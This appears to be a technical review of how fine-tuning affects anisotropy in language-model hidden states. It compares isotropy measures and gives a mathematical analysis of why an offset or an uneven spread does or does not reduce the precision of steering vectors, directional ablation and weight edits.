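# How Fine-Tuning Changes the Geometry of Language-Model Representations, and What That Means for Steering and Editing

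## Background: hidden states, anisotropy and how it is measured

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. It has from several hundred to many thousand coordinates, depending on the model, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. When the model reads a large body of text, its hidden states at a given layer form a cloud of points. The geometry of the representations means where this cloud is centred, which way it stretches and how many directions it occupies.

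In most language models, the hidden states tend to point in a similar direction and vary mostly along a few directions. This property is called anisotropy, and its absence is isotropy. Anisotropy has become a practical question because researchers now change models' behaviour by editing hidden states directly, usually in models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further after their initial training. Steering the same models before and after fine-tuning led to the hypothesis that fine-tuning makes hidden states more anisotropic. According to this hypothesis, an edit along one direction then also changes unrelated behaviour, which makes steering less precise.

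### Models, training and edits

Nearly all current language models are transformers or contain transformer layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it received:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

The running sum is the residual stream. The update $f_l$ has two parts. Self-attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final hidden state with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a vector inserted at a middle layer reaches all later layers.

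Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across a very large corpus and yields a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on something narrower. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, give the standard definitions of the three forms that matter most for chat and reasoning models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, and minimises $-\log P_\theta(y|x)$, which is the pretraining loss on a smaller and more uniform set of texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt and minimises

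$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating fixed ones. A program checks the answers, for example by testing whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

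Any of these can use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a matrix $BA$ that is added to it. $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has a small rank $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The edits are of three kinds. The simplest adds a steering vector $v$ to the hidden states while the model generates text, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers commonly compute $v$ as a difference of means, which is the average hidden state over examples that have a property (say, prompts the model refuses) minus the average over examples that lack it. Directional ablation instead removes the component of $h$ along a unit vector $r$, replacing $h$ with $h - (r^\top h)\,r$ and leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

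Rewriting a weight matrix makes a permanent change. Suppose the input $k$ to some matrix stands for "the Eiffel Tower" and the desired output is $v^*$. Replacing $W$ by

$$W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

makes the matrix return exactly $v^*$ for $k$. Any other input $x$ gets a different output too, unless its dot product with $k$ is zero. One can also make directional ablation permanent by multiplying $W$ on the left by $I - rr^\top$, after which the matrix cannot write along $r$ at all.

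An edit has high specificity if it changes only the intended behaviour. The formula for the weight edit gives reason to suspect that geometry affects specificity, because the side effects grow with the overlap between $k$ and the matrix's other inputs.

### An offset and an uneven spread

Anisotropy can refer to two properties of hidden states, a common offset and uneven spread, and either can occur without the other. We can write a hidden state as $h = \mu + x$, where $\mu$ is the mean over all hidden states at that layer. If $\mu$ is not zero, the hidden states share a common offset. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the remainder $x$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, each giving the variance along one principal axis. If a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, the spread is uneven, and their axes are the dominant directions.

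The distinction goes back to work on static word embeddings, which preceded transformers and gave each word a single vector. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) examined five sets of English word vectors and found both features in every one. The length of the mean vector ranged from a quarter of the average word vector's length (in a set trained with the CBOW method) to just over half (Skip-gram). After they subtracted the mean, roughly ten of the 300 directions had much higher variance than the rest, and a word's position along the top two correlated with how common it was. They proposed subtracting the mean and projecting out about $d/100$ dominant directions, where $d$ is the vector dimension. This improved the match with human similarity judgements by about 4% on average across 21 sentence-similarity datasets, so at least in those models the dominant directions carried little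 meaning.

The average of $hh^\top$ over all hidden states equals $\mu\mu^\top + \Sigma$, so a statistic computed from raw hidden states mixes the offset $\mu$ with the spread $\Sigma$. Computing the statistic from $\Sigma$ alone excludes the offset.

### Measures that respond to the offset

The oldest measure for language models is the mean cosine similarity of random pairs. Draw two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ from unrelated texts, compute $\cos(h,h') = h^\top h' / (\|h\|\,\|h'\|)$, and average over many draws. Zero is supposed to indicate isotropy and one an extreme lack of it. Since the two draws are independent, the average equals

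$$\Big\| \mathbb{E}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|} \Big\|^2$$

which is the squared length of the average unit vector. Only the average direction enters. A cloud that stretches enormously along one axis but does so symmetrically about the origin scores zero. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, gave this as their reason for not relying on cosines.

The mean-norm ratio is the length of the mean hidden state divided by the mean length:

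$$\text{MNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}\,h\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|}$$

If all hidden states have about the same length, the random-pair cosine is the square of this ratio. Values from three code models fit that closely. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports the range of both measures over all layers. The lowest cosine was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for the smaller StarEncoder. The lowest ratios were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97, whose squares are 0.72, 0.85 and 0.94. Reporting both adds little because both measure the offset, although the paper describes them as complementary.

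Mu and Viswanath used a third score. For a unit vector $c$, define the partition function $Z(c) = \sum_i \exp(c^\top h_i)$, and take

$$I = \frac{\min_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}{\max_{\|c\|=1} Z(c)}$$

An isotropic cloud gives nearly the same $Z(c)$ in every direction, so its score is near one. Searching every direction is impossible, so in practice the minimum and maximum are taken over the eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix of dot products between coordinates. When the exponential is expanded, the linear term contributes the length of the mean, and the quadratic term contributes the largest and smallest singular values. The score therefore responds to both offset and spread, and a change in the score doesn't show which of them changed. The score also depends on the scale of the hidden states. For a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in all directions and an offset of length $m$, it is $e^{-2m}$,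 which is 0.0025 when $m = 3$. Multiplying every hidden state by ten changes no angle and no ratio of variances, but it lowers the score to about $10^{-26}$. This makes it hard to compare two models whose hidden states differ in typical length.

### Measures that respond to the spread

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued that isotropy is strictly a property of the covariance matrix, so that a valid measure must not react when the whole cloud shifts. Their score rotates the cloud onto its principal axes, scales the vector of variances to length $\sqrt{n}$ (with $n$ the number of dimensions), measures its distance $\delta$ from the all-ones vector on a scale from zero to one, and converts the result:

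$$\iota = \frac{\big(n - \delta^2(n-\sqrt n)\big)^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

This looks more forbidding than it is. Substituting the definition of $\delta$ reduces it to

$$\iota = \frac{P - 1}{n - 1}, \qquad P = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

$P$ is the effective number of directions over which the variance is spread. It equals $k$ when the variance is split evenly among $k$ directions. IsoScore is therefore roughly the fraction of available dimensions in use.

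The effective rank is a similar count built from entropy. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ as the share of variance along axis $i$,

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The name comes from *RankMe* (2022), which proposed the quantity to predict, without labels, how well a self-supervised model's representations would serve later tasks. Li and colleagues compute it as above, from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance. The original version uses the singular values of the data matrix instead, as *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) explains. Singular values are in effect square roots of eigenvalues, so they understate how unequal the axes are. For two directions with variances of 100 and 1, the effective rank is 1.06 from eigenvalues and 1.36 from singular values.

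The last measure describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. If they follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, the exponent $\alpha$ summarises the whole spectrum. It is zero for a perfectly even cloud and larger for a more concentrated one. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found power-law spectra in the intermediate layers of three families of vision networks and reported that exponents close to 1 went with better performance on later tasks. Li and colleagues observed heavy-tailed spectra in language models as well. Unlike RankMe, the exponent means little if the spectrum does not follow a power law.

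These three measures usually rank clouds in the same order, but the sizes of the differences vary between measures. For a power law in 1,000 dimensions with $\alpha = 1$, the effective rank is about 180, or 18% of the maximum, while IsoScore is 0.03. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 lowers the effective rank to about 5. IsoScore depends more on the largest eigenvalues, and RankMe depends more on the long tail of small ones, so a training run that moved variance within the tail could change RankMe a good deal and IsoScore hardly at all.

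### The same cloud under different measures

Suppose every hidden state is a fixed vector plus zero-mean noise, $h = \mu + \varepsilon$, where the noise has equal variance in all $d$ directions and is independent between hidden states. Let $\|\mu\|^2 = 9$ and let the expected value of $\|\varepsilon\|^2$ be 1. The dot product of two hidden states is then 9 on average, and each has an expected squared length of 10. In high dimensions the actual length hardly varies, so the cosine similarity of two random hidden states is about 9/10, which is usually read as severe anisotropy.

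Subtracting the mean leaves only the noise, whose covariance is the same in every direction. The eigenvalues are all equal, IsoScore is 1, and the effective rank is $d$, the highest possible value. By these measures the cloud is perfectly isotropic. Both this result and the cosine result are correct, because the cosine describes where the cloud sits, while the centred measures describe its shape.

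The opposite case is a cloud centred on the origin, with 90% of its variance along one axis and the rest spread evenly across the others. Its random-pair cosine is zero on average, because pairs on the same side of the origin cancel pairs on opposite sides, but its effective rank is very low. The table gives the values for both clouds in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with around seven billion parameters.

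| Measure | Offset plus even noise | Centred, one dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random-pair cosine | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean-norm ratio | 0.95 | 0 |
| IsoScore | 1 | 0.00006 |
| RankMe, centred, from eigenvalues | 4,096 | 3.2 |
| RankMe, uncentred, from eigenvalues | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The last row shows the result without centring. Both clouds have the same average of $hh^\top$, so the uncentred measure cannot distinguish them, and the offset looks like a dominant direction. The result also depends on whether RankMe is computed from singular values or eigenvalues. For the uncentred offset cloud, singular values give about 3,390. Three calculations that all go by the name RankMe thus give 4,096, 3,390 and 3.2 for the same hidden states. A claim that fine-tuning raised or lowered the effective rank should therefore state whether the hidden states were centred and whether the calculation used singular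 values or eigenvalues.

Rudman and colleagues tested the offset case. They sampled points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances and moved every coordinate of the mean from 0 to 20, passing the nine-to-one ratio at 3. IsoScore stayed at 1 throughout, while the cosine and partition scores both indicated growing anisotropy. The researchers also compared three two-dimensional clouds centred on the origin, with variance ratios of 1, 3 and 75. By the cosine score, all three were fully isotropic, although the number of dimensions in use, by the IsoScore calculation, fell from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.03.

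### From the "narrow cone" to current models

Much of the early literature relies on cosine similarity. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 on sentences from a set of semantic similarity tasks. In every layer except ELMo's input layer, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was above zero. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply until two random words had almost perfect similarity in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the representations occupy a narrow cone and that anisotropy generally grows with depth. Later papers often cite this description as a settled fact about language models.

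Rudman and colleagues repeated this kind of measurement with their own score, IsoScore. It was below 0.18 for every model they tested (GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT), which confirms a very uneven spread, but it did not fall significantly from the earlier layers to the later ones. The rise in cosine similarity that Ethayarajh saw would then come from a growing offset rather than a narrowing of the cloud. They also found far lower average cosines than earlier papers had reported, and attributed the difference to noise because previous work had sampled as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise seems too small to explain the difference, since an average over 1,000 cosines has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or in the handling of tokens are more likely causes.

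They also reported that the coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector ran from −32 to 198, which explains a good part of the cone. A coordinate that averages 198 adds roughly 39,000 to the dot product of any two hidden states, whatever the words mean. A coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the others is called an outlier dimension. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that just one to three such coordinates often dominate cosine similarity in models of that generation, and that they are not the coordinates that matter most to the model's behaviour. An outlier dimension can produce an offset if its value is large and steady, an uneven spread if it is large and variable, or both. This is another reason to report offset and spread separately.

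Newer models show strong anisotropy too. Diera and colleagues found random-pair cosines of at least 0.74 in every layer of their three code models, with the highest values between 0.95 and 0.98. These figures are inflated relative to Ethayarajh's because each vector was an average over all the tokens of a program. Averaging shrinks the differences between tokens but leaves the offset unchanged. In the nine-to-one example, averaging ten tokens with independent noise would raise the cosine from 0.90 to 0.99. Real tokens in one program are far from independent, so the inflation is smaller.

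*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares the hidden states of single tokens in two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, and two state-space models, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B. State-space models replace attention with a compressed running memory of the text. The comparison used about 500,000 tokens from educational web text. The transformers had lower IsoScores, and a single principal component explained a disproportionate share of their variance. The state-space models spread their variance much more evenly and kept a higher effective rank in all but the final layers. Other transformer families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, followed a similar trend to the first two transformers.

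Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then tested whether the lopsided models hold less information and found that they mostly do not. They compressed hidden states through a bottleneck of limited width, put the reconstruction back into the model and measured how far its predictions shifted. Transformers and state-space models degraded at about the same rate, except that the last layer of the state-space models was more sensitive. Simple classifiers that read facts such as a person's occupation off the hidden states needed about the same number of dimensions in both kinds of model, and removing the top principal components hurt them to a similar degree. A very uneven cloud of hidden states can therefore carry as much usable content as an even one, so a drop in an isotropy score is not by itself evidence that a model can no longer distinguish concepts.

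The score also depends on the input text. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, fed 10,000 Wikipedia texts to models that convert a text into one vector. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only the instruction in front of the text. For gte-Qwen2, IsoScore was 0.005 with instructions for classification and 0.078 with those for search queries. Across the instruction-following models, the gap was about tenfold. Comparing a base model on plain text with its fine-tuned version in a chat format could therefore show a large difference in anisotropy that the training didn't cause.

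### Where anisotropy comes from

The oldest explanation of anisotropy concerns rare words. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) found that the word embeddings of a translation transformer clustered together, with positive cosines between almost all pairs. They attributed this to the likelihood loss. Each training step moves the output vector of the correct next word toward the current hidden state and the vectors of all other words away from it. Rare words are almost never the correct ones, so their vectors mostly move away from the same hidden states and end up close together. These words make up most of a vocabulary. In their English–German data, more than 90% of words had a frequency below one in a thousand. Many models of the time also used one matrix for both input and output vectors (weight tying), so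 their input vectors clustered too.

They proved a version of this for the limiting case of a word that never appears in the data. If some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as the word's vector grows without limit along that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region containing them) does not include the origin. As a check, they added a penalty on cosine similarity between word vectors. This spread the vectors out and improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on a standard language-modelling test.

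The proof concerns output vectors, but the edits described above act on hidden states in the middle of the network. More fundamentally, the proof requires that the convex hull of the hidden states not contain the origin. This means that all the hidden states lie on one side of some plane through the origin, which is nearly the same as having a common offset. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization, a rescaling step inside transformers, makes this condition hold almost always. In that case, the hidden states already have the offset, and the theorem explains how it affects the word vectors.

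Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested the rare-word account on models without rare words. These included language models that read and write single characters or bytes, of which there are only a few hundred. All of these language models had high random-pair cosines in at least one layer, and the purely character- or byte-based ones tended to have higher cosines than the others. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Vision transformers varied, and one (MiT) was close to isotropic. Most convolutional vision networks, which have no attention, were isotropic.

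Their alternative explanation starts from self-attention, which computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and uses the dot products between queries and keys to set how much each token draws on the others. Attention can focus sharply on a few tokens only if some of these dot products are large. When Godey and colleagues added an increasingly large common offset to the inputs of an untrained transformer block, the attention scores moved away from zero and attention became sharper. They then followed a BERT model through pretraining. Its average query and average key drifted along the same line, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones, while attention grew sharper throughout. On this account, training favours sharp attention, and a common offset is an easy way to produce it.

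The evidence for that last step is a correlation during one model's training, and an offset could just as well cause the sharpening as result from it. Support has since come from the hybrid model Jamba2, which alternates attention layers with Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that its effective rank dropped and the share of its first principal component jumped after each attention layer, and that the Mamba layers in between steadily reversed the change. All the layers share the same training data and objective, so neither can explain the difference between them. This is better evidence than a comparison of separately trained models, but it doesn't show why attention has this effect.

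Machina and Mercer (2024) reported in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, even though they are standard transformers trained with the standard objective. They traced this to the final layer normalization, which had learned to produce isotropic output. Yet Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found a single dominant direction in Pythia-1.4B, one of these models. Both results can hold if they describe different parts of the model. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz measured the residual stream, and a final normalization can rescale an uneven stream into an even output. In that case, Machina and Mercer's finding refutes the broad claim about transformers' outputs but doesn't settle whether the middle layers, where people steer, are isotropic.

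Recent work again links anisotropy to word frequency, but in a subtler way. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured how far each token's embedding moved from its own average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens stayed closer to their average than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words using data deliberately balanced across languages, the correlation was −0.2 in the smaller model and slightly positive in the larger. Their theory treats the embeddings as samples from a curved surface. Samples very close to one point show only the flat directions of the surface there and miss its curvature, so heavy use of common tokens favours a flat, low-dimensional arrangement. They also found that training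 gradients were unusually strong along the directions the activations already occupied, which would make an existing imbalance grow. The argument assumes that the surface is smooth in small neighbourhoods, which other work on token embeddings disputes.

These causes can coexist, and the explanations partly concern different properties. Godey and colleagues measured cosines, which mostly reflect the offset, while Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also measured spread. The explanations do predict different effects of fine-tuning. If token frequencies drive anisotropy, supervised fine-tuning on uniform, repetitive answers should increase it, and reinforcement learning on a model's own varied output might not. If sharp attention drives it, the effect should depend on whether the fine-tuning sharpens attention. The geometry also changes in both directions during pretraining, so fine-tuning does not start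 from a fixed point from which anisotropy can only increase. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models first collapsed during pretraining, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted again, while the training loss fell almost steadily.

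## Mathematical analysis: what an uneven space does to directional edits

Even if fine-tuning makes a model's hidden states more anisotropic, edits don't necessarily become less precise. Much of the arithmetic of steering doesn't depend on how the hidden states are distributed. The parts that do are affected differently by an offset common to all the states than by an uneven spread across directions.

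### The offset in a steering vector

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, modelled the hidden states on texts that show some behaviour as a sum of three parts. With $\mu$ for the common offset, as before,

$$h_i = c_i f + \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

The vector $f$ represents the behaviour, $c_i$ is how strongly text $i$ shows it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else about the text. If the $\varepsilon_i$ average out to zero over many texts, the mean hidden state approaches $\bar c f + \mu$, so steering with this mean adds the offset $\mu$ along with the behaviour. If $\bar c f$ has length 1 and $\mu$ is perpendicular to it with length 3, the offset makes up 90% of the mean's squared length, and the mean's cosine with $f$ is 0.32. The cosine between two such vectors for unrelated behaviours would be 0.9. In GPT-2 XL,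 Jorgensen and colleagues found that vectors made this way for fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories all favoured the same five words, among them "enormous" and "fateful".

Subtracting the mean of a second set removes the problem:

$$m_+ - m_- = (\bar c_+ - \bar c_-)\,f + (\bar\varepsilon_+ - \bar\varepsilon_-)$$

The shared offset cancels exactly in a difference of means, whatever its length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a more general result. If every hidden state changes from $h$ to $Ah + t$, a difference $v$ between hidden states changes to $Av$, and the shift $t$ cancels. Fine-tuning that only added the same vector to every hidden state would therefore leave every difference of means unchanged.

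The offset cancels only if both sets share it. If the positive examples are in a chat format and the negative ones are plain text, the effect of the format stays in the vector. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate text and images with the same weights. The hidden states for the two kinds of token lie in separate regions, so their offsets differ a great deal. The researchers computed each vector within one modality, from 100 text pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", or 100 pairs of edited images. The text and image vectors for many concepts pointed in similar directions. In the middle layers of one model, UniAR, text vectors had on average 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had on average 74% of the effect of text vectors on text.

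Directional ablation lacks this protection, even when its direction $r$ comes from a difference of means. It subtracts $(r^\top h)\,r$, and $r^\top h$ includes $r^\top \mu$, so it also shifts every hidden state by the same $-(r^\top\mu)\,r$. Subtracting $r^\top(h-\mu)\,r$ instead avoids this shift.

### Why unevenness alone has no side effects

Suppose a later part of the model detects some property with a linear readout, $w^\top h$. Steering changes the result by

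$$w^\top(h + \alpha v) - w^\top h = \alpha\, w^\top v$$

This expression does not contain the offset $\mu$ or the covariance $\Sigma$. The side effect on a property depends only on the steering strength and the inner product of the property's readout with the steering vector. If that inner product is zero, steering does not change the property, however elongated the cloud of representations is, so anisotropy by itself does not imply side effects.

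Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, reached a compatible result from another direction. They looked for the smallest affine change, in expected squared distance, that moves the mean of one class of hidden states onto the mean of another. The solution is to add the difference of means, and it holds for any covariance. They then required the second moments to match as well, which gives the map

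$$h \mapsto A(h - m_-) + m_+, \qquad A = \Sigma_-^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_-^{1/2}\Sigma_+\Sigma_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_-^{-1/2}$$

When the two classes have the same covariance, $A$ is the identity and only the translation remains. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that difference-of-means steering therefore implicitly assumes equal covariances. Each class can still vary much more in some directions than in others, as long as both classes vary in the same way. Two round clouds of different sizes violate the assumption.

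The geometry does affect directional ablation, which changes a readout by $-(r^\top h)(w^\top r)$. This change has mean $-(r^\top\mu)(w^\top r)$ and variance $(w^\top r)^2\, r^\top\Sigma r$. A larger offset or variance along $r$ makes the change bigger, but a readout perpendicular to $r$ still doesn't change.

### What would connect anisotropy to side effects

The hypothesis that anisotropy makes steering less precise needs at least one more premise. The candidates are overlap between $v$ and other readouts, scaling by vector length, nonlinearity in later layers, and error in estimating $v$.

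An uneven space could affect edits most directly by increasing the overlap between a steering vector $v$ and the readouts, the directions $w$ that later layers use to read properties from the hidden state. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If steering vectors and readouts all lay within the same 20 dimensions, the figure would be 0.22, and an edit would disturb many other properties. But anisotropy describes how much the hidden states vary, and a later layer can still put a large weight on a direction in which they vary little. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's finding that models with uneven representations hold about as much usable content as those with even ones gives some reason to doubt that low effective rank confines the readouts to a few dimensions. Measuring $w^\top v$ directly would settle whether they overlap more.

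Scaling matters because many implementations rescale the difference of means. Zeng and colleagues rescale each vector to unit length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does the same, then sets the strength in proportion to the length of each token's hidden state. The average squared length of a hidden state is $\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$, so a longer offset increases the strength. In a cloud where the offset accounts for nine tenths of this sum, hidden states are about 3.2 times as long as they would be without it, and the same nominal setting pushes them about 3.2 times as far. If fine-tuning lengthened the offset, the same relative strength would push the tuned model further than the base model, and comparing the two would not separate the effect of a stronger push from that of a less precise one.

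Nonlinearity brings both parts of the geometry back in. Take the simplest nonlinear readout, $q(h) = h^\top Q h$ with a symmetric matrix $Q$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes it by $2\alpha\, h^\top Q v + \alpha^2 v^\top Q v$. Over the whole cloud, this change has

$$\text{mean } \; 2\alpha\,\mu^\top Qv + \alpha^2 v^\top Qv, \qquad \text{variance } \; 4\alpha^2\, v^\top Q\Sigma Qv$$

The offset changes the average effect of steering, and the spread makes the effect vary from token to token. The normalization step at the start of each transformer block is a relevant nonlinearity because it divides the hidden state by its length. If the offset is long, a steering vector of fixed length contributes less after this division. Setting the steering strength in proportion to the hidden state's length roughly compensates, so how much of the behaviour passes through normalization determines whether this scaling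 corrects a comparison or distorts it.

The later layers are also trained only on hidden states inside the cloud. A push of length 5 along an axis with a standard deviation of 30 stays well inside it, but the same push along an axis with a standard deviation of 1 ends up where the later layers have had almost no training. Through this mechanism, edits along low-variance directions carry the greatest risk of strange side effects.

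### Estimation error: a worked example

In practice, researchers estimate a steering vector from a few dozen to a few thousand examples, and the error in that estimate depends on the covariance. Suppose a space has 1,000 dimensions and, within each class, one axis has variance 1,000 and the other 999 have variance 1. The true difference between the class means has length 2 and lies along one of the unit-variance axes, so the high-variance axis is unrelated to the behaviour. We estimate the difference by drawing 100 independent examples from each class and subtracting one sample mean from the other.

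The error in each class mean has covariance $\Sigma/100$, so the error in their difference has covariance $\Sigma/50$. The expected squared length of the estimated vector is

$$4 + \frac{1000}{50} + \frac{999}{50} = 4 + 20 + 19.98 = 43.98$$

About 45% of the expected squared length ($20/43.98$) lies on the unrelated dominant axis. If all 1,000 axes had variance 1, the expected squared length would be 24, and any one unrelated axis would account for 0.02 of it, or less than 0.1%. The table also includes an even cloud with the same total variance as the uneven one.

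| Cloud | Expected squared length | On the true axis | On the dominant axis (or any one unrelated axis) | Variance lost by ablating that axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis with variance 1,000, the rest 1 | 43.98 | 9.1% | 45% | 50% |
| Every axis with variance 1 | 24.00 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Every axis with variance 1.999 | 43.98 | 9.2% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

Even in the round cloud with unit variances, five sixths of the expected squared length is error. The total expected squared error is $2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/n$ for $n$ examples per class, so it depends on the total variance and not on how that variance is distributed across axes. In the round cloud, the error is spread over a thousand axes, so little of it affects a readout aligned with any one of them. In the uneven cloud, half of the error falls on a single axis. Its sign on that axis is random, so two samples of prompts can produce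 vectors that push activations in opposite directions along it.

The 45% figure is a share of the expected squared length. The average share in a single sample is lower, about 32%, because a few samples with very large errors raise the expectation. Ablating the estimated vector rather than the dominant axis would remove about 16% of the total variance on average, compared with 0.1% in either round cloud.

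The rest of the model determines whether the misplaced error does any harm. Along the dominant axis, the error is typically $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5, which is more than twice the intended shift of 2. A readout that weights both axes equally would therefore show a larger change in the unrelated property than in the intended one. But the dominant axis has a standard deviation of about 32, so the error there is only 0.14 standard deviations, the same as on every other axis. If later layers give less weight to axes that vary more, the error does no more damage on the dominant axis than elsewhere. The covariance of the hidden states doesn't show how later layers weight the axes.

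### How paired prompts reduce the error

The example assumed unrelated texts in the two classes. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, instead used pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the letter of the answer at the end. The steering vector is the average difference within pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

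This equals the difference between the two class means, so pairing changes the error and not the target. Whatever the question contributes to both hidden states cancels within the pair. Along an axis with variance $\lambda$, if the two members of a pair have correlation $\rho$, the error variance falls from $2\lambda/n$ to

$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\rho)}{n}$$

With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.95 on every axis, the error in the example shrinks by a factor of 20. Two thirds of the expected squared length now lies on the true axis and 17% on the dominant one. Unpaired sampling would need 2,000 examples per class to do as well. Panickssery and colleagues also preferred hundreds of varied pairs to the single pair used by an earlier method, reasoning that averaging reduces noise.

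Neither pairing nor a larger sample removes a systematic difference between the two sides of the pairs. In the Llama 2 experiments, the activations always separated by answer letter, A or B, whatever the behaviour. The difference between the letters cancels only if A marks the target behaviour in half of the pairs. If A marked it in 80% of them, the vector would contain 60% of that difference.

A fair test of the hypothesis would therefore build the prompts the same way for both models. A tuned model could have a far more uneven spread than its base model and still give an equally accurate steering vector if the prompt pairs are well matched. If the examples are unmatched, an increase in the tuned model's total variance could make the vector less accurate.

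### Whitening and the choice of metric

Whitening replaces $h$ by

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

so that the cloud has mean zero and equal variance in every direction. In whitened coordinates, the uneven cloud of the example is identical to the round one with unit variances. This might suggest that anisotropy is only a matter of description. For linear computations that is largely right, as Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrates. If a layer computes $Wh$, we can replace $h$ by $Dh$ and $W$ by $WD^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $D$, and the output stays the same. The angles between hidden states do not. In the new coordinates, the cosine of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

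$$\cos_D(u,v) = \frac{(Du)\cdot(Dv)}{\|Du\|\,\|Dv\|}$$

This depends on $D$ only through the metric $D^\top D$, which is the identity for the ordinary cosine and $\Sigma^{-1}$ after whitening. For variances of 1,000 and 1, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a whitened cosine of −0.998. Cain transformed the hidden layer of a small network trained on handwritten digits in this way. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.13 on average, and the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after overlapped by 72%. In the other test network, a small image classifier, the cosines changed less (0.05) and the overlap was the same.

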